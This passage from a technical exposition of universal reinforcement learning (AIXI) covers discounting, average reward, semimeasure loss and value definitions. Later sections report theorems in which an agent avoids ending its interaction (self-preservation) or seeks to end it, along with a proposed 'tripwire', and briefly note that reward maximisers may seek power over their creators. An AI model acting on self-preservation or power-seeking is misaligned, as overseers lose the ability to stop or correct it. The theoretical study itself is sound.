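When we sum from k onwards, nearly all the terms on both sides cancel, leaving 1/k < Γ_k < 1/(k−1). So Γ_k is close to 1/k, and the remaining weight halves when k + h is about 2k. The effective horizon is therefore about k, the agent's age, which means it is about 100 steps at step 100 and 10,000 steps at step 10,000.

| Weight γ_t | Remaining weight Γ_k | Effective horizon at step k |
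|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | Half of the remaining steps |
| γ^t | γ^k / (1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ), the same at every step |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/k | k |
| 1/(t ln² t), from t = 2 | About 1/ln k | About k² |

A natural interpretation of geometric discounting is that the agent survives each step with probability γ and does not care about anything after its death, so γ^t is the chance that it is still alive to enjoy a reward at step t. But geometric discounting also gives the agent a constant horizon, which is a handicap if it is meant to cope with any environment. Hutter remarks that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task. A constant horizon also weakens the motive to explore. When an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines, even the best Bayesian policy can get stuck with an inferior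 machine for any γ below 1, because the benefit of what it would learn comes too far in the future.

An agent whose horizon grows with its age avoids this problem. Hutter reports that with weights like 1/t², such an agent's performance approaches the best achievable in slot-machine problems. The same holds more generally in environments where the agent can observe all it needs to know and no mistake is permanent. These weights also avoid having to choose a time scale such as m or 1/(1 − γ) in advance. He adds that people of age k years seem not to plan much more than k years ahead.

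In his 2003 paper, he goes further and favours the weight 2^-K(t), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t. These weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason as the weights of the universal prior, and their horizon grows faster than any computable function. An environment can still make such an agent more short-sighted by giving smaller rewards later.

### Discounting and changes of plan

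In the weight 1/t², t is the agent's age. An agent could instead weight each reward by how far away it is, counting from the current step. Lattimore and Hutter call such weights sliding and show that they usually make the agent abandon its own plans.

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Economists often explain such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away a weight such as 1/(1 + d). At first the $110 is worth more, 110/32 ≈ 3.44 compared with 100/31 ≈ 3.23. Thirty days later it is worth less, 110/2 = 55 compared with 100. Another defect of hyperbolic weights is that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so a reward of 1 per step is again worth an infinite amount. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which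 makes the sum finite and changes little else.

Their main theorem identifies all the weights that never cause a change of plan. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t. The agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a number α_k with

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

To keep its preferences consistent as it ages, the agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, but may not change their proportions. Multiplying every value by α_k leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Changing the proportions can reverse a preference. Suppose two rewards, one at step t_1 and the other at step t_2, are sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at age 1. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by age k, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a small adjustment to the rewards gives it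 a strict preference at age 1 that it reverses at age k.

With sliding weights, the theorem implies geometric discounting. The weight at age 2 for step t + 1 equals the weight at age 1 for step t, since both rewards are equally far away. By the theorem, it also equals α_2 times the weight at age 1 for step t + 1. Each weight is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before it. The economist Robert Strotz had already shown in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind of sliding discounting.

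The age-based weights 1/t² are consistent too, because the agent never revises them. The agent does become more patient as it ages. At step 1 it gives the next reward a quarter of the weight of the present one, and at step 100 about 98 per cent. But it already gave the rewards at steps 100 and 101 the same relative weights when it planned at step 1.

A sliding window of fixed length is the most damaging example. Suppose an agent counts only the present reward and the next one, and at each step t can either wait or collect a one-time reward of 1 − 1/t. Collecting one step later would always give slightly more reward, so the agent plans to wait once and then collect. At the next step it makes the same calculation and waits again. It never collects anything, although every value it computes is finite and correct. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and so discount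 in this way, as does the Monte-Carlo agent that Veness and colleagues built. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare in games, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

Letting the window grow with the agent's age does not help by itself. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent that plans up to step k² at step k can also perform very poorly. In the waiting example, the end of the plan always moves further away before the agent reaches it. The weights 1/t² avoid this because they give the agent a growing horizon without changing the relative weight of any two future rewards.

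Small inconsistencies in how an agent weights rewards at different ages do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the value an agent loses by later changing its plan is at most a sum of the differences between its weights at successive ages, plus a remainder that they can make small. Rounding errors in geometric weights, for example, cannot cause anything like the endless delay.

### Environments that pay at most 1 in total

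Geometric discounting does two jobs, as Legg and Hutter observe: it keeps the sum finite, and it settles how much the agent prefers early rewards. Their requirement that no environment pay more than 1 in total moves both jobs into the environment. The value is then a plain sum:

V(π, μ) = E[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …] ≤ 1

This approach removes the need to choose a discount function. An environment's rewards can also encode preferences that a single list of weights cannot, such as favoring speed in one task and patience in another. But as Lattimore and Hutter note, without a discount function, whoever controls the agent loses a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

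The condition has to set the same limit on total reward for every environment. Requiring only that each environment's total be finite would admit all the hypotheses about the button, even though the expected total across them is infinite. Legg and Hutter's condition excludes all of them, since even hypothesis 1 gives a total reward of 2. Dividing the rewards under hypothesis k by 2^k would readmit them and make the expected total 1, but rewards that last a million steps would then count no more than rewards that last two.

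Legg and Hutter answer the objection that a universe need not respect such a limit by saying that the limit applies to the goal system, not the world. They consider making this system part of the agent, but an agent with complete control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum. The most accurate model would therefore keep the agent, environment and goal system separate.

This answers the objection for designed reward signals, because a goal system can keep a running total and send 0 once the total reaches 1. But the limit can still cause problems. If a medical robot receives 0.01 for each day its patient is well, it has no reason to care about the patient after the hundredth such day. To make the robot care for longer, a designer has to use smaller rewards or rewards that shrink over time, which amounts to choosing a discount function after all.

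### Average reward per step

The average reward over the first m steps is

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

and one can try to define the value of an endless life as the limit of U_m as m grows. This limit, where it exists, lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. It treats all steps alike and needs no choice of lifetime or weights. It also ranks an agent that receives 1 at every step above one that receives 1/2.

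But rewards from any finite period don't affect the long-run average. If an agent behaves arbitrarily for the first million steps and optimally from then on, its average is often the same as if it had behaved optimally from the start. Pressing the button has an average value of 0 under every hypothesis, because the payments always stop. Researchers who study simpler environments break such ties with the differential gain, which sums the differences between the rewards and their long-run average. Hutter replies that in general environments this sum may oscillate without converging, which is the earlier convergence problem in a slightly different form.

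The average reward need not converge either. Hutter gives the example of a reward sequence with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each block twice as long as the last.

| Block just finished | Steps so far | Total reward | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
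| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 128 zeros | 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

Each block of zeros is twice as long as the block of ones before it, so the average is exactly 1/3 whenever a block of zeros ends. When a block of ones ends, the average is slightly above 2/3 and gets closer to 2/3 each time. The average keeps moving between about 2/3 and 1/3, so it has no limit, even though every reward is 0 or 1.

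One could use the lowest value that the average keeps returning to, here 1/3, which exists for any bounded rewards. But then the value in the mixture can differ from the weighted average of the hypotheses' values. Suppose hypothesis A predicts the sequence above, hypothesis B predicts the same sequence with ones and zeros exchanged, and both have weight 1/2. Each hypothesis gives a value of 1/3, so their weighted average is also 1/3. In the mixture, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the value is 1/2. The result therefore depends on whether one averages first over hypotheses or over time. With summable discount weights and bounded rewards, both orders always give the same result.

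### When average and discounted reward agree

Discounted value exists at every step k, but it may not converge as k goes to infinity. Hutter compares its limit with the limit of the average reward, assuming that rewards are bounded and that the discount weights have a finite sum and never increase.

If both limits exist, they are equal, in any environment and for any such weights. Whether one limit's existence guarantees the other's depends on how fast the horizon grows:

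- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, and the average reward has a limit, then the discounted value has one too.
- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, and the discounted value has a limit, then the average reward has one too.

Strictly, the conditions concern Γ_k/γ_k, a quantity closely related to the effective horizon. Weights such as 1/t² meet both conditions, so with these weights one limit exists if and only if the other does.

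The horizon matters when rewards come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros. The average reward settles only if each block is short compared with the time already passed. In that case, a horizon proportional to the agent's age covers many blocks and averages them out. But if the blocks keep getting longer, a constant horizon eventually fits inside a single block, and the discounted value depends on which block the agent is in.

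| Rewards | Average reward | Weights γ^t | Weights 1/(t(t+1)) | Weights 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

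In the last row, discounting succeeds where averaging fails. With weights of 1/(t ln² t), the horizon at step k is about k², which covers more and more of the doubling blocks as k grows, so the value converges to 1/2.

The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the agent gives no weight to the steps with reward 1, its discounted value is 0 at every age, but its average reward is 1/2.

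The theorem implies that the choice between discounting and averaging doesn't change what counts as good long-run performance when both limits exist. But the two criteria aren't interchangeable for choosing actions, because an agent acts at a finite age, when its discounted value depends on the weights and its long-run average doesn't distinguish between most of the actions it could take next.

### Whether a best policy exists

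Even when every policy has a finite value, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with the waiting problem, in which an agent can collect a reward once and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. An agent that does not discount can always gain by waiting one more step.

Every total reward in this example is below 1, so the example satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition on environments. The condition therefore guarantees that values are finite, but not that a best policy exists.

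Discounting with γ_t = 0.9^t gives waiting a price:

| Step t | Reward 1 − 1/t | Weight 0.9^t | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.531 | 0.443 |

For any γ, comparing steps t and t + 1 shows that waiting one more step is better only while t is less than 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is about 3.16, so the best time to act is step 4. For γ = 0.9999 the agent waits until about step 100. As γ approaches 1 the best time goes to infinity, and in the limit the agent waits forever, just as it does when its lifetime goes to infinity. Choosing γ very close to 1 therefore doesn't approximate an agent without discounting.

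The existence theorem that Leike and Hutter use covers all these cases. It guarantees that an optimal policy exists when rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

Let V* be the least upper bound on the values of all policies, and let π_1, π_2, ... be a sequence of policies whose values approach V*. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies start with the same action. Since there are also finitely many percepts, infinitely many of those agree on how to respond to each possible first percept. Repeating this for every later step defines a policy π* that, for any n, agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence on the first n steps.

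If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted rewards of two policies after step n differ by at most Γ_{n+1}. So the unnormalised value of π* is at least V* − Γ_{n+1} for every n. Because the weights have a finite sum, Γ_{n+1} shrinks to zero as n grows, so the value of π* is exactly V*.

This last step fails for the waiting problem without discounting. The policies "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on have values that approach 1. For any n, all but finitely many of them do nothing during the first n steps, so they converge to the policy "never act". But the remaining weight Γ_{n+1} does not shrink to zero here, and almost all of the value comes from later and later steps. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a failure of continuity, and they use continuity to extend the existence result to goals other than reward.

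Lattimore and Hutter state a version of the theorem that also allows weights with an infinite sum. They instead require the expected remaining reward to go to zero over time, which restricts the environments. They state this condition for each policy separately, which is too weak, because the waiting problem satisfies it but has no best policy. In that problem, a policy expects no further reward once it has acted, and a policy that never acts expects none at any point. The proof above works if the condition holds for all policies at the same rate, so that after some step no policy can expect more than a given small amount. Summable weights with bounded rewards guarantee this, because the remaining reward is never more than Γ_{n+1}.

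If no policy is optimal, an agent can also follow one that is nearly optimal. As long as the least upper bound on expected reward is finite, some policy comes as close to it as we like, but someone has to choose how close is enough. In the undiscounted waiting problem, an agent that only has to be within 0.01 of the bound can act at step 100.

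## Hypotheses that leave some probability unassigned

Bounded rewards and summable discount weights keep expected reward finite even if, under some hypotheses, percepts stop partway through a history. These conditions do not determine what value to assign to the time after percepts stop, and different conventions for assigning it can lead the agent to different actions.

### Why AIXI's class contains semimeasures

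An environment is a semimeasure if its program may halt or run forever without producing the next percept. It is a measure if the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to one.

No algorithm can filter out all the programs that stop producing percepts, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program p, we can build an environment that produces one percept, then runs p, and produces further percepts only after p halts. This environment is a measure if p halts and only a semimeasure if p runs forever, so an algorithm that could tell which it is would also determine whether p halts.

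One could also look for a universal mixture that is a measure from the start. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains why this fails. A universal mixture has to dominate every hypothesis, which means giving each history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Leonid Levin showed that an algorithm can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Their weighted sum is itself lower semicomputable and dominates them all. A lower semicomputable measure cannot even dominate all computable measures, for two reasons:

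- An algorithm can compute such a measure to any accuracy. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so rising estimates for all the other strings give a falling estimate for the remaining one.
- An algorithm can then build a sequence in which each bit is the one that the measure makes less likely, up to a small error. The measure's probability for the first n bits shrinks towards 0 as n grows. But the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty is computable and always gives it probability 1, so no fixed fraction is small enough.

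*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines a mixture without the programs that stop, but Leike and Hutter report that this mixture is not even limit computable. Meulemans and colleagues also keep semimeasures in their recent theory, in which a single program generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Some of their possible universes therefore halt or run on without further output.

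### Semimeasure loss

The semimeasure loss of environment ν, after history h and action a, is

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

where e runs over all possible percepts. It is the probability that no next percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter use a version that also multiplies by the probability of reaching h, which gives the chance that the interaction gets exactly that far and then stops.

The mixture's loss is the average of the hypotheses' losses, weighted by their posterior weights. Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal weight and agree on the first three percepts, after which B stops. After the third percept, the mixture's loss is 1/2. If a fourth percept arrives, B's weight and the mixture's loss both fall to 0. The loss of the universal mixture never falls to exactly 0, because for every history some program produces that history and then stops.

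### Normalisation

Solomonoff normalisation, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, divides each probability by the total that the environment assigns at that step:

ν_norm(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / Σ_e′ ν(e′ | h, a)

If an environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.2, the unassigned probability of 0.5 is its loss. Normalisation raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected next reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

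Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, call this method the most philosophically and technically attractive way to normalise, though not the only one. They add that most researchers have kept the unnormalised mixture because it is easier to work with. According to Hutter, normalising preserves the mixture's dominance, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable.

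For predicting sequences from a computable source, normalising the mixture makes little difference. Normalisation never lowers the probability of a history, so the normalised mixture predicts just as well. Lattimore and colleagues found an exception when only part of a sequence follows a pattern. Suppose each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, but the odd bits can be anything. The normalised mixture always learns to predict the even bits. For some such sequences, the probability that the unnormalised mixture gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. Its probability for the wrong bit still goes to 0, because normalising can only raise that probability and the normalised value goes to 0. The missing probability must therefore be semimeasure loss, which means the mixture keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending.

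Loss can also mislead an agent that seeks information instead of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers actions whose outcomes it finds hard to predict. There are two equally likely hypotheses. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, which is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 under both. Only α can tell the agent which hypothesis is true, but the agent's measure of uncertainty adds up −p · log₂ p over the percepts and ignores the loss:

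- Under the mixture, α gives each percept a probability of 0.05, so its score is 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.43.
- β gives percept 0 a probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.5.

The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing. After normalisation, α scores 1 and β scores 0, so the agent chooses α.

However, normalisation can hide danger from an agent that maximises reward. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 under a hypothesis with weight 0.01, and ends the interaction under a hypothesis with weight 0.99. The mixture gives the reward a probability of 0.01 and leaves the other 0.99 unassigned. The normalised mixture gives the reward a probability of 1. Normalising amounts to assuming that the interaction will continue whatever the agent does next, which excludes every hypothesis under which the action would end it.

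### Iterative and recursive value

The alternative is to leave the loss in place and define value so that it can handle histories that end. Leike and Hutter compare two such definitions in their computability paper. Let ν(e_1…e_t) be the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e_1 to e_t when the agent follows policy π. Then

iterative value = (1/Γ) · lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_1…e_m} (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_1…e_m)

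recursive value = (1/Γ) · Σ_t Σ_{e_1…e_t} γ_t r_t · ν(e_1…e_t)

The iterative value multiplies the total reward up to step m by the probability that the history reaches step m. If the environment stops earlier, the rewards the agent received before then don't count. As m goes to infinity, only histories that continue forever count.

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the history reaches the step at which that reward arrives. Rewards received before the end therefore keep their full value. The name comes from an equivalent form, which builds the value after a history h from the next reward and the value of what follows:

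W(h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} W(hae))

Here t is the next step, a is the action that π takes after h, and hae is the history extended by that action and the percept e. The two definitions agree for a measure, under which the interaction continues forever with probability 1.

Leike and Hutter show that recursive and iterative values can differ greatly when a hypothesis leaves some probability unassigned. In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The recursive value of α is 100 times that of β. But the iterative value of α is 0 because its history does not continue, so an agent that maximises iterative value takes β and forgoes 99 per cent of the reward available from α.

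The one-line formula for AIXI is also iterative, even though AIXI's lifetime is finite. It sums over programs that produce every percept up to step m, so a program that gives high reward but stops one step before m contributes nothing. Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative form is a natural adaptation of the search that programs use in two-player games, and that it is a problem only because semimeasures can end early. The recursive form gives the true expected reward in such environments and also allows a nearly optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable.

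### An action that pays more but may end the interaction

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the effect of loss with an agent that chooses between two actions at each step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The discount weights are γ_t = 2^-t, which add up to 1.

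An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks in a row, which has probability 2^-t. The recursive values of the two policies therefore build up as follows:

| Step t | Weight | Contribution, always 1 | Chance of a reward, always 2 | Contribution, always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
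| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| All steps | 1 | 1 | | 2/3 |

In closed form, the value of always taking action 2 is

Σ_t 2 · 2^-t · 2^-t = 2 · Σ_t 4^-t = 2/3

At the first step, the two actions have the same expected reward, since a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 is worth 1 on average. Always taking action 1 is better because action 2 also puts all later rewards at risk.

An agent that always takes action 2 collects a total discounted reward of 2 · (1 − 2^-m) up to step m, and it reaches step m with probability 2^-m. The product goes to 0 as m grows, so this policy has an iterative value of 0. Always taking action 1 still has a value of 1, because its history never ends.

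Both definitions favour action 1 here, but normalisation makes action 2 the better choice. It removes the risk of the interaction ending and leaves the rewards unchanged, so always taking action 2 has a value of 2. The choice also depends on when the interaction can end. If each reward of 2 arrived just before the interaction might end, the agent would receive the reward at step t with probability 2^-(t−1). The recursive value of always taking action 2 would then double to 4/3, and the agent would choose action 2.

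### Loss as an end state with reward 0

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. The paper defines death as receiving no further percepts. The agent picks each action after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

They compare this with another way to model death, in which the agent enters a state that it can never leave. For any environment μ, they construct a second environment μ′ in four steps:

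- Add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
- Give every ordinary percept the same probability as in μ.
- Give the death percept the probability that μ leaves unassigned.
- After the first death percept, produce the same percept forever, whatever the agent does.

The probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1, so μ′ is a measure. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same recursive value in μ and μ′. Histories without a death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. The value in μ′ has extra terms only for steps after death, where the reward is 0.

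An agent that maximises recursive value acts as if it would receive a reward of 0 at every step after the end, although nobody has specified such a reward. The theorem does not show that semimeasure loss measures a real danger, because a program that stops producing output may just be a bad predictor of a world that continues. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they propose treating the loss as ignorance instead.

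### When the agent avoids or seeks the end

An implicit reward of 0 is the worst possible outcome if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues use this to prove two theorems about an agent that knows the true environment μ. Both theorems rely on the fact that an action certain to end the interaction has a value of exactly 0, because every term of the recursive value has the probability of a percept as a factor, and all those probabilities are 0.

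**Self-preservation.** If rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one available action has a nonzero value, the agent does not take an action that is certain to end the interaction. Such an action has a value of 0, while the nonzero value must be positive because a sum of non-negative rewards cannot be negative.

**Death-seeking.** Suppose rewards are bounded and always negative, and some available action is certain to end the interaction. Any action that might not end it has a positive probability of producing a percept with a negative reward. If the present step has a positive discount weight, the value of such an action is below 0, which is the value of ending the interaction. The agent therefore takes an action that is certain to end it.

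Neither theorem covers an action that might end the interaction but is not certain to, and an agent with positive rewards may accept that risk if the action's reward is high enough. If action 2 gave a reward of 4 in Wyeth and Hutter's example, always taking it would be worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe action. With these discount weights and a risk of 1/2, the agent prefers action 2 whenever its reward is more than three times that of action 1.

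Now subtract 3 from every reward in the original example, so that action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. The recursive values become

always 1: −2 · Σ_t 2^-t = −2

always 2: −1 · Σ_t 4^-t = −1/3

The agent now prefers action 2, because it loses the 3 only at steps it lives to see. Let S(π) be the expected share of the discount weight that falls on steps the agent lives to see. Replacing each reward r by c·r + d changes the recursive value as follows:

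new value = c · old value + d · S(π)

For a measure, S(π) is 1 for every policy, so d does not affect the ranking. In this example, though, S is 1 for always taking action 1 and only 1/3 for always taking action 2, so subtracting 3 lowers the first value by 3 and the second by only 1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

The preference reverses once we subtract more than 0.5, when both rewards are still positive. For example, if we subtract 0.6 instead of 3, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, the values of the two policies are 0.4 and about 0.47, and the agent chooses the risky action.

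Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device, which they call a tripwire. An agent whose rewards are always negative has a reason to destroy itself once it is capable enough, instead of improving itself further. This tripwire would work through the agent's own goal, whereas others require designers to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against a highly intelligent agent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a major design problem.

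### Giving the end its own reward

The designer can make the agent's choices independent of where zero lies on the reward scale by adding an explicit end state to the environment, with reward r_d at every step after the end. Adding a constant to every reward then changes r_d too. Because the probabilities in the extended environment add up to 1, this changes every policy's value by the same amount.

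In the action-1-or-2 example, suppose the end state originally has a reward of 0. The values of always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 are still 1 and 2/3, respectively. After subtracting 3 from every reward, including the end state's, the value of always taking action 1 is −2. The value of always taking action 2 is −7/3, which is the sum of −1/3 from the steps before the end and −3 · (1 − 1/3) = −2 from the steps after it, so the agent still prefers action 1.

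| Convention | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1 after subtracting 3 | Always 2 after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive value | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Normalised environment | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Explicit end state, shifted with the rest | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |

Normalisation also keeps the same preference after the shift, but only because it rules out the possibility that the interaction ends. Adding an explicit end state keeps the original preference while still accounting for that risk.

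The designer still has to decide how good or bad the end is compared with ordinary rewards. Giving the end state a reward of r_d leads to the same choices as leaving its implicit reward at 0 and subtracting r_d from every ordinary reward. Subtracting 3 from the ordinary rewards alone therefore has the same effect as leaving them at 1 and 2 and giving the agent 3 at every step after the end, which is more than it can earn at any step while it survives. The reversal is a sensible response to that reward, even if the designer never meant to offer it.

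### What the agent learns by surviving

AIXI does not know the true environment, so it has to estimate the risk from its mixture ξ. If the true environment is a computable measure, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the actual history. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the estimated loss L_ξ goes to 0.

If the true environment μ is risky, Martin and colleagues show that the estimate can go wrong. They compare μ with its normalised version μ_norm, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends, and assume that both are in the hypothesis class. Each time the agent takes an action and receives another percept, Bayes' rule gives

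new ratio of weights, μ to μ_norm = old ratio · (1 − L_μ(h, a))

The ratio of μ to μ_norm never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk of ending. Only the agent's end could favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot learn from that.

Suppose an agent in the action-1-or-2 environment always takes action 2. It considers just two hypotheses, the true environment and its normalised version, and gives them equal weight at first. Each survival halves the ratio:

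| Risks survived | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance that the next action ends the interaction | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, 1,024 out of 1,025 agents that survived ten such risks would be in the safe environment. But an agent in the risky environment becomes more confident that it is in the safe one each time it survives, and its behaviour moves further from that of an agent that knows the risk.

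Martin and colleagues also prove a result about the limit. If μ is computable and the agent uses the universal prior, the estimated loss goes to 0 along the actual history, with probability 1 under μ, even though μ is risky. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between the predictions of μ_norm and ξ:

Σ_t E_μ[(μ_norm − ξ)²] ≤ Σ_t E_μ_norm[(μ_norm − ξ)²] ≤ ln 2 · K(μ_norm)

The first inequality holds because normalisation never lowers the probability of a history. The second is Solomonoff's bound on the total prediction error under a computable measure. Since the sum is finite, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept approach those of μ_norm, which add up to 1.

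The limit result holds with probability 1, so it can fail on a set of histories that has probability 0. If an agent faces a 1/2 risk of death at every step, the histories on which it survives forever form such a set, and the result may fail on all of them. The result about the ratio of weights does not have this gap, because it holds on every finite history.

Both results concern the actions the agent takes, and its beliefs about other actions may never change. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one that is always safe and one that is like jumping off a cliff. If rewards are non-negative, an agent that believes the jump is deadly never jumps. While it stays away, a hypothesis under which jumping is fatal predicts the same percepts as one under which it is harmless, so their relative weights stay the same however long the agent lives. AIXI can therefore become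 certain that it will survive on its present course and still believe that a different action would kill it.

Learning from survival also complicates the proposed tripwire. Suppose a death-seeking agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that an action ends the interaction with probability 0.9 and that the action is harmless. If the agent tries the action and survives, the weight of the first hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 1/11. The agent's estimate of the chance that another attempt will end the interaction falls from 0.45 to about 0.08, although the true chance may still be 0.9.

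## General utility functions and worst-case expectations

When an interaction ends, the recursive value scores it by the rewards the agent has received so far. Other goals may have no such default. For example, if an agent has to keep a greenhouse warm for as much of its life as possible, someone has to decide how good a history is when percepts stop on day 12. Wyeth and Hutter address this problem by replacing the discounted reward sum with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each whole history.

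One motive for using general utility functions is safety, because an agent that maximises an external reward signal may seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they give it. A utility function lets designers specify a goal directly, so percepts need not contain rewards. Other researchers had already proposed particular utility functions for agents like AIXI, such as one that assigns higher utility to surprising percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define expected utility rigorously for a general class. In a note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls it an early conference version without complete proofs, and says he does not imagine that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down.

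### From a semimeasure to a probability measure

A utility function may depend on the whole history, so its expectation needs a probability distribution over whole histories, including those that end. A semimeasure gives only the probability of reaching a given history. For a fixed policy, let ν(h) be the probability that the policy and the environment produce a history that begins with h. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem states that the values ν(h) determine exactly one probability measure P over the set of finite and infinite histories.

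The probability that the interaction reaches h and stops there is

P(h) = ν(h) − Σ ν(hae)

where the sum runs over all possible next actions a and percepts e. This is the semimeasure loss at h, multiplied by the probability of reaching h. Applying the same equation to each ν(hae), and then to each step after that, gives

ν(h) = Σ_g P(g) + P(infinite histories that begin with h)

where g runs over h and all its finite extensions. For the empty history, ν is 1, so P adds up to 1.

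In the action-1-or-2 environment, an agent that always takes action 2 receives at least t rewards with probability 2^-t. It therefore receives exactly t rewards with probability 2^-t − 2^-(t+1) = 2^-(t+1), which is 1/2 for no rewards, 1/4 for one and 1/8 for two. These probabilities add up to 1 over all t, so infinite histories have probability 0.

Expected utility is now an ordinary average of u under P. A history that stops after t rewards of 2 has a discounted total of 2 · (1 − 2^-t), so always taking action 2 is worth

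Σ_t 2^-(t+1) · 2 · (1 − 2^-t) = Σ_t (2^-t − 4^-t) = 2 − 4/3 = 2/3

with t starting at 0. This is the recursive value again, but the same average works for any other bounded way of scoring finite histories.

### Death or ignorance

How to score a finite history depends on what the missing probability means. If it is the chance that the interaction ends, as Martin and colleagues propose, each finite history is a possible outcome and needs its own utility.

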